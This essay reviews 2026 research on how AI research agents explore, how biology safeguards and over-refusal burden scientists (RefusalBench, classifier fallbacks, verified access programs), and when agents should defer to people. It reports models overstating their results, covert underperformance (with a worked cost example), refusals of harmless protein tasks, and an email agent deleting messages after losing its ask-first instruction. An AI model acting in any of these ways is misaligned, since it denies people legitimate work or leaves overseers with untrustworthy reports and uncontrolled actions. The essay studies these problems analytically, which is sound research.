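Stronger agents can run many experiments and still fail. In *UNSATZ*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked nine models to work out the equations behind 80 simulated systems. One system has two competing populations and two hidden food stores. The agent can measure the populations, change the food supply or hold one population fixed, and each experiment uses part of a limited budget. The agent writes the equations, and separate software fits their coefficients to the data. The agent succeeds if its equations accurately predict new situations, including runs much longer than any it has seen.

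GPT-6 Astra solved 48 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the others solved between 17 and 24. The weaker agents did not hold back from experimenting. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 used about 90% of their budgets on average, close to GPT-6 Astra's 93%, but solved only about a third as many systems.

Ji and colleagues examined 490 failures by fitting the true equations, with the coefficients left blank, to the data each agent had obtained. The fitted equations passed the tests in 268 cases (55%), and in another 180 they passed when the fitting software started from the correct coefficients. The data were inadequate in only 42 cases, so they conclude that the agents' main difficulty was working out which quantities exist and how they interact.

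This probably understates the role of poor experiments. Data can be good enough to fit the right equations but too poor to suggest them or rule out the alternatives. An agent that never ran an experiment showing signs of a second food store would have had little reason to include one in its equations.

Still, there is good evidence that agents misread their data. In one ecology system, DeepSeek's revisions to its equations cut their error on the purchased data by 76% but raised their error on the hidden tests from 0.29 to 126, because the new equations let a population grow without limit at levels DeepSeek had not tried. Across all the agents, 235 of the 510 investigations with more than one submission ended with equations that predicted worse than an earlier version.

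In an ecology system that it solved, GPT-6 Astra fitted equations with one food store and equations with two, and compared them as the data came in. Ji and colleagues recommend testing a model under conditions where it could fail, rather than under the conditions used to fit it. Conditions where a model could fail are often unfamiliar, so an agent that avoided them would also miss many of its own mistakes.

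### Research tasks and mathematics

Real research tasks show both problems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

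In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, which suggests too little exploration. They also struggled to identify the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. More attempts would therefore not necessarily have helped them choose a good one.

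Results in mathematics from the same months were very different. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code (*...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026).

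Some results also went against expert expectations. In November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

Language models can clearly produce new ideas, but mathematics makes those ideas easier to use. If one attempt in a hundred gives a result worth $10,000, an attempt is worth $100 on average, which justifies spending $10 on computing but not $1,000 on laboratory time. Proof checkers also identify correct proofs without relying on the model's opinion of its own work. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's unreleased model may be more capable than the models Epoch AI tested. Even so, it suggests that cheaper trials and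 better checks would help research agents as much as encouraging them to be bold.

### Does safety training make agents timid?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to behave cautiously. It might also make the model explore less in harmless searches, but none of these studies isolates that effect. JafariRaviz and colleagues did not compare versions of a model with and without safety training. Ye and colleagues identified one cause of narrow exploration, but it was training on task rewards, not safety training.

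Claude Opus 4.5 explored most widely in these tests, even though Anthropic gives its models extensive safety training. Such training therefore doesn't rule out broad exploration, but it might still reduce it. Researchers could test this by giving safety training to one of two identical models and comparing how both explore harmless worlds. Models also refuse or covertly underperform on some sensitive subjects, but that doesn't explain why they search a hidden curve so poorly.

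Until someone runs that test, task rewards are the better-supported explanation, at least for small models. Weakening a model's safeguards to make it more curious could add risk without fixing the problem.

### Choosing experiments in order to learn

A common way to increase exploration is to make a model's output more random. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that this produces variety without making the agent curious. They describe two agents that study a new material. One generates many hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. The other keeps several rival hypotheses, uses each to predict the results of possible experiments, and runs the experiment it expects to be most informative. It then updates its hypotheses and uses them to choose the next experiment.

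Amayuelas and colleagues define a curious agent as one that predicts how its surroundings will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions for what it expects to learn, and keeps the improvement after the original observations have left its context. An open-ended curious agent also chooses its own questions. They argue that current agents lack most of this because a language model's weights stay fixed while it works. However, they accept that a model can improve its predictions from new text in its prompt. Their argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of how people usually build agents than as a claim about the limits of language models.

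Rewarding an agent for surprise can also go wrong. An agent rewarded for whatever it fails to predict may watch television static forever, since static never becomes predictable. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. A common solution is to reward learning progress, the rate at which the agent's predictions improve, which is zero for static.

An agent that chooses tasks by learning progress can keep improving at endless trivial variations. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) adds a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting. Suppose an agent can already collect six pieces of wood and is improving equally fast at collecting seven and at making a stone pickaxe. The language model will probably label the seven-piece task boring. OMNI then multiplies that task's weight by 0.001, so the agent practices making the pickaxe about 1,000 times as often.

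Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were too hard to learn. They counted a task as learned once the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table shows typical results.

| How the agent chose tasks | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
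| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 |

The language model's judgments worked almost as well as a perfect list of the interesting tasks. But the boring tasks in this test mostly involved larger quantities of the same item, which made them easy to recognize. A model trained on people's writing may also overlook what people overlook. The most novel scientific papers took about four years to overtake ordinary ones in citations, so a model of current human interest might have rated some of them uninteresting.

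### AutoDiscovery's search for surprises

AutoDiscovery looks for results that change a language model's mind. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, describe a system that receives a dataset but no research question and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a promising point in a tree of the hypotheses it has already tested.
2. A language model reads the results along that branch and proposes a new hypothesis and a test.
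3. The system asks the model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true. It then runs the test on the data, shows the model the result and asks *n* more times.
4. It records whether the result was a surprise and credits that to every point on the branch.

If the model answers yes *k* times before the test and *j* times after it, the system estimates the model's average belief as

before: (1 + *k*)/(2 + *n*)

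after: (1 + *k* + *j*)/(2 + 2*n*).

Suppose the model answers yes 8 times out of 10 before the test and once out of 10 afterward. Its average belief falls from 9/12, or 75%, to 10/22, or about 45%. This counts as a surprise because the belief crossed 50%. If the model had still answered yes 5 times out of 10 after the test, its belief would have fallen only to about 64%, which would not count as a surprise.

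The system also measures the size of the change. It represents the belief before and after as two probability distributions, *P* and *P*′, and calculates their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Bayesian surprise = *D*(*P*′ ‖ *P*).

This is zero if the distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. In the example it is about 2.4.

To choose where to search next, the system gives each branch a score:

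surprises/*N* + *C* × √(2 ln *M*/*N*).

*N* is the number of visits to the branch, *M* is the number of visits to the point it grows from, and *C* sets how strongly the system favors less-visited branches. Suppose one branch has given 10 surprises in 40 visits and another has given 1 in 5. With *C* = 1 and *M* = 45, their scores are 0.69 and 1.43. The system explores the second branch because it has had far fewer visits, even though its rate of surprises is slightly lower. Another rule limits how quickly any point can gain new branches, which stops the search from spreading too thinly.

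Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, testing 500 hypotheses on each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods and did best on 17 of the datasets. People with advanced science or engineering degrees judged hypotheses from four of the datasets and agreed that 67% of AutoDiscovery's surprises were surprising. When the same search instead rewarded hypotheses that the language model directly called surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were 11%, 15% and 21%, respectively.

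Measuring a change of belief works better than asking a model whether something is surprising. But human judges rated the findings from all four versions about equally interesting and useful, so the surprising results were not more valuable. A surprise may also come from the model's ignorance or from chance. If 500 hypotheses about a dataset were all false, tests with a 5% false-positive rate would appear to confirm about 25 of them, and a system that looks for surprises would tend to favor those errors. Researchers should therefore check the findings on new data.

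AutoDiscovery only analyzes existing data, so a bad idea wastes some computing time but harms nobody. In a laboratory, an unexpected explosion would also count as a surprise, so an agent that pursued surprises there would need a separate limit on harm.

### How much freedom should a search have?

Open-ended search goes further than AutoDiscovery by producing new things indefinitely, often without a fixed goal. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a conflict between creativity and control in this kind of search. The designer sets the incentives but does not specify the products, much as a regulator sets the rules of an economy. For example, evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans, who invented birth control.

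They compare two societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists study and share, which prevents some harm but also much of the progress. People can sometimes steer an open-ended process, as breeders did when they produced tame foxes in about 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads failed to control it and damaged local ecosystems.

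Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search can find what people want without ever trying something catastrophic. They suggest a benchmark in which a robot learns as many new behaviors as possible without once crashing into a wall. SafeOpt can meet a similar requirement when danger changes gradually and the agent can measure it. An open-ended search may create dangers nobody has thought to measure, and Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations for that case.

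Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. By their definition, such a system always goes on to produce things that an observer with fixed knowledge finds harder to predict, so they conclude that its dangers are inherently hard to foresee. But their definition also requires that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting the system. Their argument is therefore stronger against relying on a single safety test before release than against continuous monitoring.

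Sheth and colleagues also propose that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third, but this is too strong as a general rule. Small-scale tests can make a new reaction much safer with only a short delay, and better checks made the simulated LabGuard laboratory both safer and less restrictive. Such a tradeoff does appear once a laboratory has made all such improvements, and Sheth and colleagues sensibly recommend different balances for art, drug discovery and industrial control.

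In one of their examples, an agent working through a person's email had been told to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the record and dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. JafariRaviz and colleagues used summaries to help models explore, and this method could create the same risk, so an agent that relies on it should keep its safety instructions outside the text it summarizes.

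*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that too little diversity can make AI less safe. The concern is Knightian uncertainty, meaning possibilities nobody can list or assign odds to in advance. Most machine learning prepares systems for problems their designers expect. Training hard against those problems can make a system more fragile when something else happens, because it learns to rely on its designers' assumptions. Evolution instead produces many different organisms, and those that cannot cope die out. Zebra mussels from Europe thrived in North America's Great Lakes, where they had not evolved.

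This is a good reason to keep several hypotheses, methods and agents instead of refining one. But in evolution, failed species die out while others survive and keep evolving. A laboratory can copy this with simulated reactions or small vials, but not with an experiment that might start a pandemic. Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can make AI more robust, but argue that they can also produce failures that are harder to predict.

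## What biology safeguards cost researchers

A research agent may also hold back because its developer has restricted a whole subject. Developers restrict biology because someone could use a capable model to make a weapon. These safeguards respond to a request's subject rather than its novelty. Vaccine makers have grown influenza virus in hens' eggs for decades, but a safeguard may still block a question about how they do it. A rule with a wide safety margin stops harmless work, much as avoiding the unfamiliar does. Developers and researchers have measured some of that loss for biology safeguards.

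### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and blocked almost all biology queries from the start. Small AI systems called classifiers checked requests and answers for restricted content. When a classifier flagged something, a weaker model answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch (HLTH, 2026) and later Opus 5.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone who wanted to build a biological weapon. Harmful and beneficial requests can look the same. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic expected its classifier to block many harmless requests.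 It accepted this because a single misuse could be catastrophic, and because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

This is a reasonable argument for a temporary block. Biologists could still use the older models, so they were no worse off than if the release had been delayed, and people in other fields gained. But biologists did lose whatever an unrestricted Fable 5 would have added to their work.

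pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers over Anthropic's rerouting of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions, and The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described "a flood of false positives". Anthropic had expected to frustrate legitimate biology users. These reports show that people were annoyed, but they don't measure how much research was lost.

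In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new version cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers far more questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and gives clinicians more help. It still hands over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

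The 85% cut is an average over all users, so it is a poor measure of the change for researchers. Suppose the original classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks a day, 900 on everyday questions and 100 on professional research. An 85% cut leaves 150. Those could include all 100 of the research fallbacks, with everyday fallbacks down from 900 to 50. In that case, researchers would be blocked as often as before.

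Anthropic said in its August announcement that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use work can be used for both good and harm), but it did not say how many harmful requests the classifier misses. That figure matters because a developer can reduce false positives either by building a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or by making the same classifier less strict, which lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic describes the update as the first kind, but without the miss rates before and after, outsiders can't check how much of the 85% reduction came from telling requests apart more accurately.

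### The same task with three different targets

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measures refusals across many models using 47 sets of three matching requests about protein design. Within a set, the task stays the same and only the target protein changes. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds to a human growth-factor receptor, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a toxin from *Staphylococcus*. The researchers classify these targets as benign, borderline and dual-use, respectively, based on public lists of dangerous organisms and toxins.

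In May 2026 they sent all 141 requests to 19 models, five times each, with a short instruction to act as a helpful computational biology assistant. Three other AI models judged the answers. The share of strict refusals ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. (The paper defines strict refusal in two slightly different ways and in one place gives the range as 0.6% to 94.9%, but the difference is too small to affect its conclusions.)

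Three models refused more than half of the requests about harmless human proteins, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, refused 77%. For these proteins, the four Claude models together refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. The safeguards therefore restricted designing new proteins much more than analyzing existing ones, even though they don't test for novelty.

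Nearly all of the Claude refusals cited safety policy in much the same words. Weidener and colleagues infer from this that a filter around the model may have produced many of them, so their figures describe the whole service researchers use, not the model alone.

### Why the refusal rate alone misleads

A model can have a high refusal rate because it recognizes danger well or because it refuses nearly everything. To separate the two, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test distinguishes two groups:

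*J* = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused.

Suppose two models each receive 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones. The first refuses 90 of the dangerous requests and 85 of the harmless ones, so its *J* is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The second refuses 80 of the dangerous requests and 5 of the harmless ones, so its *J* is 0.75, although it refuses less than half as many requests in total. A model that refuses every dangerous request and no harmless ones has a *J* of 1. Refusing everything, refusing nothing and tossing a coin all give 0.

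| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | All requests refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

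Kimi K2.6 refused most often but hardly distinguished between targets. Grok 4.20 was only seventh by refusal rate and had the highest *J*.

But a higher *J* doesn't always mean a safer model, because *J* weights both kinds of error equally. Grok refused far fewer harmless requests than Claude Opus 4.6, but it let through 18% of the dual-use ones, while Opus 4.6 let through none. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the rates in the table apply, Opus 4.6 does less harm overall when missing a dangerous request is more than about 1,650 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Missing a request that could help start a pandemic could easily be that much worse.

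It is also unclear whether a model should refuse the dual-use requests at all. Weidener and colleagues wrote them as legitimate research, and a protein that binds to a toxin might be an antidote. They therefore also ran 15 requests that openly sought something harmful and had no protective purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused these 96% of the time. When they replace the dual-use requests as the dangerous group, its *J* rises from 0.13 to 0.92, close to Grok's 0.97. Whether Gemini seems well calibrated or lax therefore depends on whether one thinks scientists should get help with toxin binders or considers the subject too risky. The three most permissive models are harder to defend because each refused only 1 of 75 attempts at the openly harmful requests.

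Refusal counts also miss partial help. Gemini gave a hedged or incomplete answer to 64% of the dual-use requests. Those answers may have left out the dangerous details, or included them with a warning.

The comparison between versions of Claude Opus is the clearest evidence that a safeguard can become a greater burden on researchers. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but version 4.7 usually refused 23 requests that 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them about harmless human proteins. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration, since the refusal rate for dual-use requests stayed at 100%. But the benchmark could not detect an improvement in a rate that was already 100%, and it included no disguised harmful requests, which a stricter filter might be better at stopping. It is therefore unknown whether the added refusals have any benefit to weigh against the well-established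 burden on legitimate users.

All five researchers work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and report that models have refused their routine tasks. They may have an interest in looser safeguards, although they published their code and most of their data. The results can also depend on the opening instruction. When the researchers tried four other instructions on five of the models, refusal rates changed by 27 to 87 percentage points for the three models from other companies, compared with at most 7 for the two Claude models. Grok was not among the five, so it might not rank first under a different instruction. The tests predate Fable 5, and they measured refused requests rather than lost discoveries.

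### One refusal in a long chain

A scientist who gets a refusal in a chat can rephrase the question or ask another model, but an automated pipeline may stop. To design a protein, an agent might predict the target's structure, design a new protein to fit it, choose its amino acid sequence, and write code to check the result. Each step needs the output of the one before, so a single refusal can leave the design unfinished.

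For harmless human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10% of requests for structure prediction, 39% for new proteins, 48% for sequence design and 27% for code. If refusals at different steps were independent, a project that needed all four steps would get through only about 21% of the time. The same projects probably trigger refusals repeatedly, so more would finish than that estimate suggests. Even if the overlap were complete, only about 52% would finish, because sequence design alone would stop the rest. Weidener and colleagues also cite an earlier test of protein-design agents in which three of six leading models refused every task.

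When a model refuses a step in an unattended laboratory, the laboratory can lose instrument time as well as the answer. If this had happened while Liu and colleagues' dye agent was working alone, the instruments could have stood idle for hours until someone checked on them.

A fallback disrupts research less than a refusal does because the weaker model can continue the work, as long as its own safeguards allow the task. The results then come from two models, so a laboratory would want to record which model handled each step.

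### Access for verified researchers

The August update could not have solved the problem for professional biologists, however good the classifier, because a vaccine developer and a would-be attacker can send identical requests. AI developers have therefore started to check who is asking.

Anthropic sells the same model in two forms: Fable, which has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, and Mythos, which is limited to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes additional biology safeguards on Fable, so the restriction remained after the first model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that, by late November 2026, life scientists could apply for the newest Mythos through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program. The program also covers Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that are more permissive for biology but still present. Anthropic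 keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. This partly replaces blocking requests in advance with checking them afterward, which suits honest researchers but may come too late to prevent misuse by others.

Comparing the two forms gives a rough measure of what the stricter safeguards remove. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The average loss is small because most of the benchmark's score did not depend on the blocked areas. But Opus 5.5, a weaker model, scored 58.7%, so a biologist whose whole project falls in a blocked area could lose much more than 0.7 points.

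In protein design, safeguards may matter more than the choice of model. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on designing proteins that bind a target, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A protein designer would lose little by using Opus 5.5 if its safeguards didn't stop it from answering.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a separate model for biology and drug discovery that can plan experiments and use scientific databases. On a task of predicting what unpublished RNA sequences do, the best of its ten submissions beat more than 95% of earlier scores from human experts. OpenAI first offered the model in April to qualified business customers in the United States, and eligible organizations anywhere have been able to apply since September. An organization must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and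 limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. Everyone else can use a free add-on that connects OpenAI's ordinary models to more than 50 biology databases and tools.

A second route, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its services. Only institutions with an OpenAI service agreement are eligible. In describing the program, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

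These conditions favor large organizations. A drug company already has security staff, a biosafety committee and a legal department to sign the agreement. A two-person start-up or an independent scientist may work just as safely but have none of these, and a graduate student depends on the university to apply. Even scientists at established institutions can miss out. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to academic and nonprofit laboratories, but biologists and chemists who took one could still use only Opus-class models. Anthropic was also setting up a program with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos, but it had only just enrolled its first participants.

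Verified users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their work. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time because of US export controls, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organizations after the government approved. A laboratory that builds a year-long project around one restricted model takes on that risk.

Verification serves researchers better than a blanket block because it can open dual-use work to people with a good reason to do it without opening it to everyone. But an approved organization may employ someone dangerous or have its password stolen. The right level of access and the checks required for it depend on how likely these failures are and how much harm they could cause.

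### When a model holds back without saying so

A researcher who gets a refusal or a visible fallback at least knows that something has intervened. If the model secretly held back instead, it would deliberately do poor work and present it as its best effort.

If an agent secretly underperforms instead of openly refusing a task, the team gets a wrong answer and doesn't know to give the task to a person or another model. Suppose half of a team's ideas would work, and an honest agent gets a workable idea to succeed 80% of the time. When that agent reports a failure, the chance that the idea was workable is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%, so the team reasonably drops it. If the agent instead spoils half of its attempts, it fails on 60% of workable ideas, and the chance that a failed idea was workable rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or about 38%. The team still assumes 17%, so after abandoning 200 ideas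 it expects to have lost about 33 good ones, when the real number is about 75. If it later discovers what the agent did, it has to repeat all 200, because it can't tell from the record which failures were real.

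## Deciding when to act, test, ask or stop

If an agent openly hands over a decision, the team at least knows which work the agent left undone. But every question takes someone's time, and the person who answers may be wrong too, so the agent needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking.

### The basic rule

Suppose the chemistry agent would choose a wrong setting with probability *p*, and a chemist would choose wrongly with probability *h*. An error costs *L* and asking costs *q*. Acting alone then has an expected cost of *pL*, and asking has an expected cost of *hL* + *q*, so asking pays when

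(*p* − *h*)*L* > *q*.

Suppose *p* is 5%, *h* is 2% and *q* is 10. If an error causes a loss of 1,000, asking reduces the expected loss by 30, which is more than *q*, so the agent should ask. If an error causes a loss of 100, asking reduces the expected loss by only 3, so the agent should act without asking. The two choices are equally good when the loss from an error is about 333.

Novelty matters under this rule only because an agent usually makes more mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but the chemist may too. If both would be wrong about a new family of catalysts 30% of the time, asking the chemist wastes 10, however serious an error would be.

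The rule also fails if the agent misjudges its own error rate. An agent that believes it errs 0.5% of the time, but actually errs 5% of the time, thinks the chemist is four times as likely to be wrong, so it never asks. Telling it that the stakes are high makes it favor acting alone even more. If an error costs a million, this agent accepts an expected loss of 50,000 when asking would have reduced it to about 20,000.

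The agent may have two more options. It could run a small preliminary test, which here costs 3 and catches half the errors in time to correct them. It could also stop, which gives up an experiment worth 500. The table shows the expected cost of each choice.

| Cost of an error | Act | Test, then act | Ask | Stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5.5 | 12 | 500 | Act |
| 1,000 | 50 | 28 | 30 | 500 | Test |
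| 10,000 | 500 | 253 | 210 | 500 | Ask |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,503 | 2,010 | 500 | Stop |

A novelty-averse agent that had never seen the reaction would stop in every row. In the first row, it would give up an experiment worth 500 to avoid an expected loss of 5.

Testing also protects against overconfidence better than asking does, because the agent doesn't have to believe that someone else knows more. The agent that puts its error rate at 0.5% never asks, but it still tests once an error costs more than 1,200. In the third row it would test, and the true expected cost would be 253, close to the lowest available.

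### Learning when an expert does better

To use the rule, the agent needs estimates of both error rates for the case at hand. Older systems estimated only their own, and passed a case to an expert whenever their confidence fell below a fixed level. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, in which the system also learns which cases the expert tends to get wrong. In their example, a program that detects skin cancer is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the program should make the diagnosis despite its low confidence. They prove that the older method is equivalent to learning to defer when the expert does equally well on every case.

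Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a system to decide when to defer to an expert. If asking carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the system to be right. They add a "defer" output to an ordinary classifier and train it on past cases with both the right answer and the expert's answer. In each case, training rewards the classifier for choosing the right label, and also for deferring if the expert was right.

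With ideal training, the score for each label is its probability of being correct, divided by 1 plus the expert's probability of being correct. The score for deferring is the expert's probability divided by the same number. If the best label has an 80% chance of being correct and the expert has a 90% chance, the scores are 0.8/1.9 = 0.42 and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, so the system defers. The proof assumes that the classifier can represent any function and that training finds the best one.

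In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag used real people's labels for small photographs to simulate an expert who was right 95.2% of the time. Their model labeled about half of the photographs itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and left the rest to the expert. Together, the model and the expert were right 96.3% of the time. Deferral can therefore halve an expert's work and still improve the results, at least when new cases resemble the ones the model learned from.

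*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) tested how well AI systems choose which cases to defer when images differ from those they were trained on. The systems were trained on about 101,000 photographs of the eye to detect glaucoma, a disease that can cause blindness. Two learned when to defer, while five others estimated their own uncertainty and deferred when it was high. When the researchers added visual noise to the photographs, one of the learned systems consistently deferred cases it would have gotten right and kept cases it got wrong. Some of the uncertainty methods still worked, but they tended to be overconfident, and a small change in the deferral threshold could suddenly make a system defer everything.

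Wundram and Baumgartner also tested photographs from a camera that was new to all the systems. No system diagnosed these acceptably, so they did not measure deferral on them. But deferral matters most when a system can no longer do its job. A laboratory that buys a new instrument would want to know whether its agent detects that its predictions have become unreliable.

### Every question tires the person who answers

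The expert's error rate can also change during the day. Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most work on deferral assumes a fixed rate, although fatigue and bias change it. Their system checks the expert's recent record before deciding whether to defer. On image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection, it adapted to these changes better than earlier methods.

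A simple example shows why this matters for an agent that asks often. Suppose a chemist wrongly decides 1% of requests on a quiet day, and the rate for the whole day rises by 1 percentage point for every 100 requests. The agent errs 5% of the time, an error costs 1,000 and a question costs 10. If the agent sends *n* requests in a day, the total gain is

*n* × (30 − 0.1*n*).

The gain peaks at 2,250 with 150 requests. It falls to zero at 300 requests, because the chemist is wrong 4% of the time and the small remaining advantage is only enough to offset the interruptions. Above 300 requests, the laboratory would do better if the agent never asked. Making an agent ask about everything unfamiliar may therefore make the answers to its most important questions less reliable.

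### Robots that ask when several options remain

Another approach sets the threshold from a target success rate. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues describe KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. Someone might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. The robot takes four steps:

1. The language model writes four possible actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here".
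2. The model gives each option a score, and the scores add up to 1.
3. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If the threshold is 0.1 and the model gives 0.6 to the plastic bowl and 0.3 to the metal one, both options remain and the robot asks. If the model gives 0.95 to the plastic bowl, only that option remains and the robot acts.

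The threshold is set by conformal prediction. The researchers collect about 400 example situations, label the right action in each, and record the model's score for it. For a target of 85%, they choose the highest threshold that at least 341 of the 400 right actions reached. In practice they set it slightly lower, to allow for an unlucky set of examples. The right action will then be among the remaining options at least 85% of the time in new situations of the same kind. If the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action, the robot succeeds at least that often.

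This guarantee holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate, but the robot then has to ask for help more often. In one kitchen task, the robot asked for help 67% of the time with one of Google's language models and 86% of the time with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5.

Ren and colleagues also had a real robot arm sort toy food according to a person's tastes, which the instructions only partly described. The robot succeeded in 74% of trials, just under the 75% target. When it never asked for help, it succeeded in 38%. However, it asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, so it could hardly have worked unattended.

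For a research agent, the main weakness is that the threshold stays the same however harmful an error would be. The robot applies the same standard to choosing the wrong snack and to putting metal in a microwave. A designer could set a stricter target for dangerous actions, but that takes many more examples. To keep the failure rate to ε without asking every time, the method needs at least 1/ε − 1 examples, which is 999 for a failure rate of one in a thousand and 999,999 for one in a million. Labeling 400 examples took the researchers between 1.5 and 4 hours, so labeling a million would take at least 3,750 hours, and a new kind of reaction wouldn't have that many examples to label.

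The target is also an average over all situations. Suppose 95% of an agent's tasks are routine, and it succeeds at 99% of those but only 40% of the unfamiliar ones. Its overall success rate is 96%, which meets a 95% target even though it fails at most unfamiliar tasks. If the agent then moves to a project where every task is unfamiliar, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Letting people overrule the agent

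KnowNo asks because its designers programmed it to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would choose to let a person stop it. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

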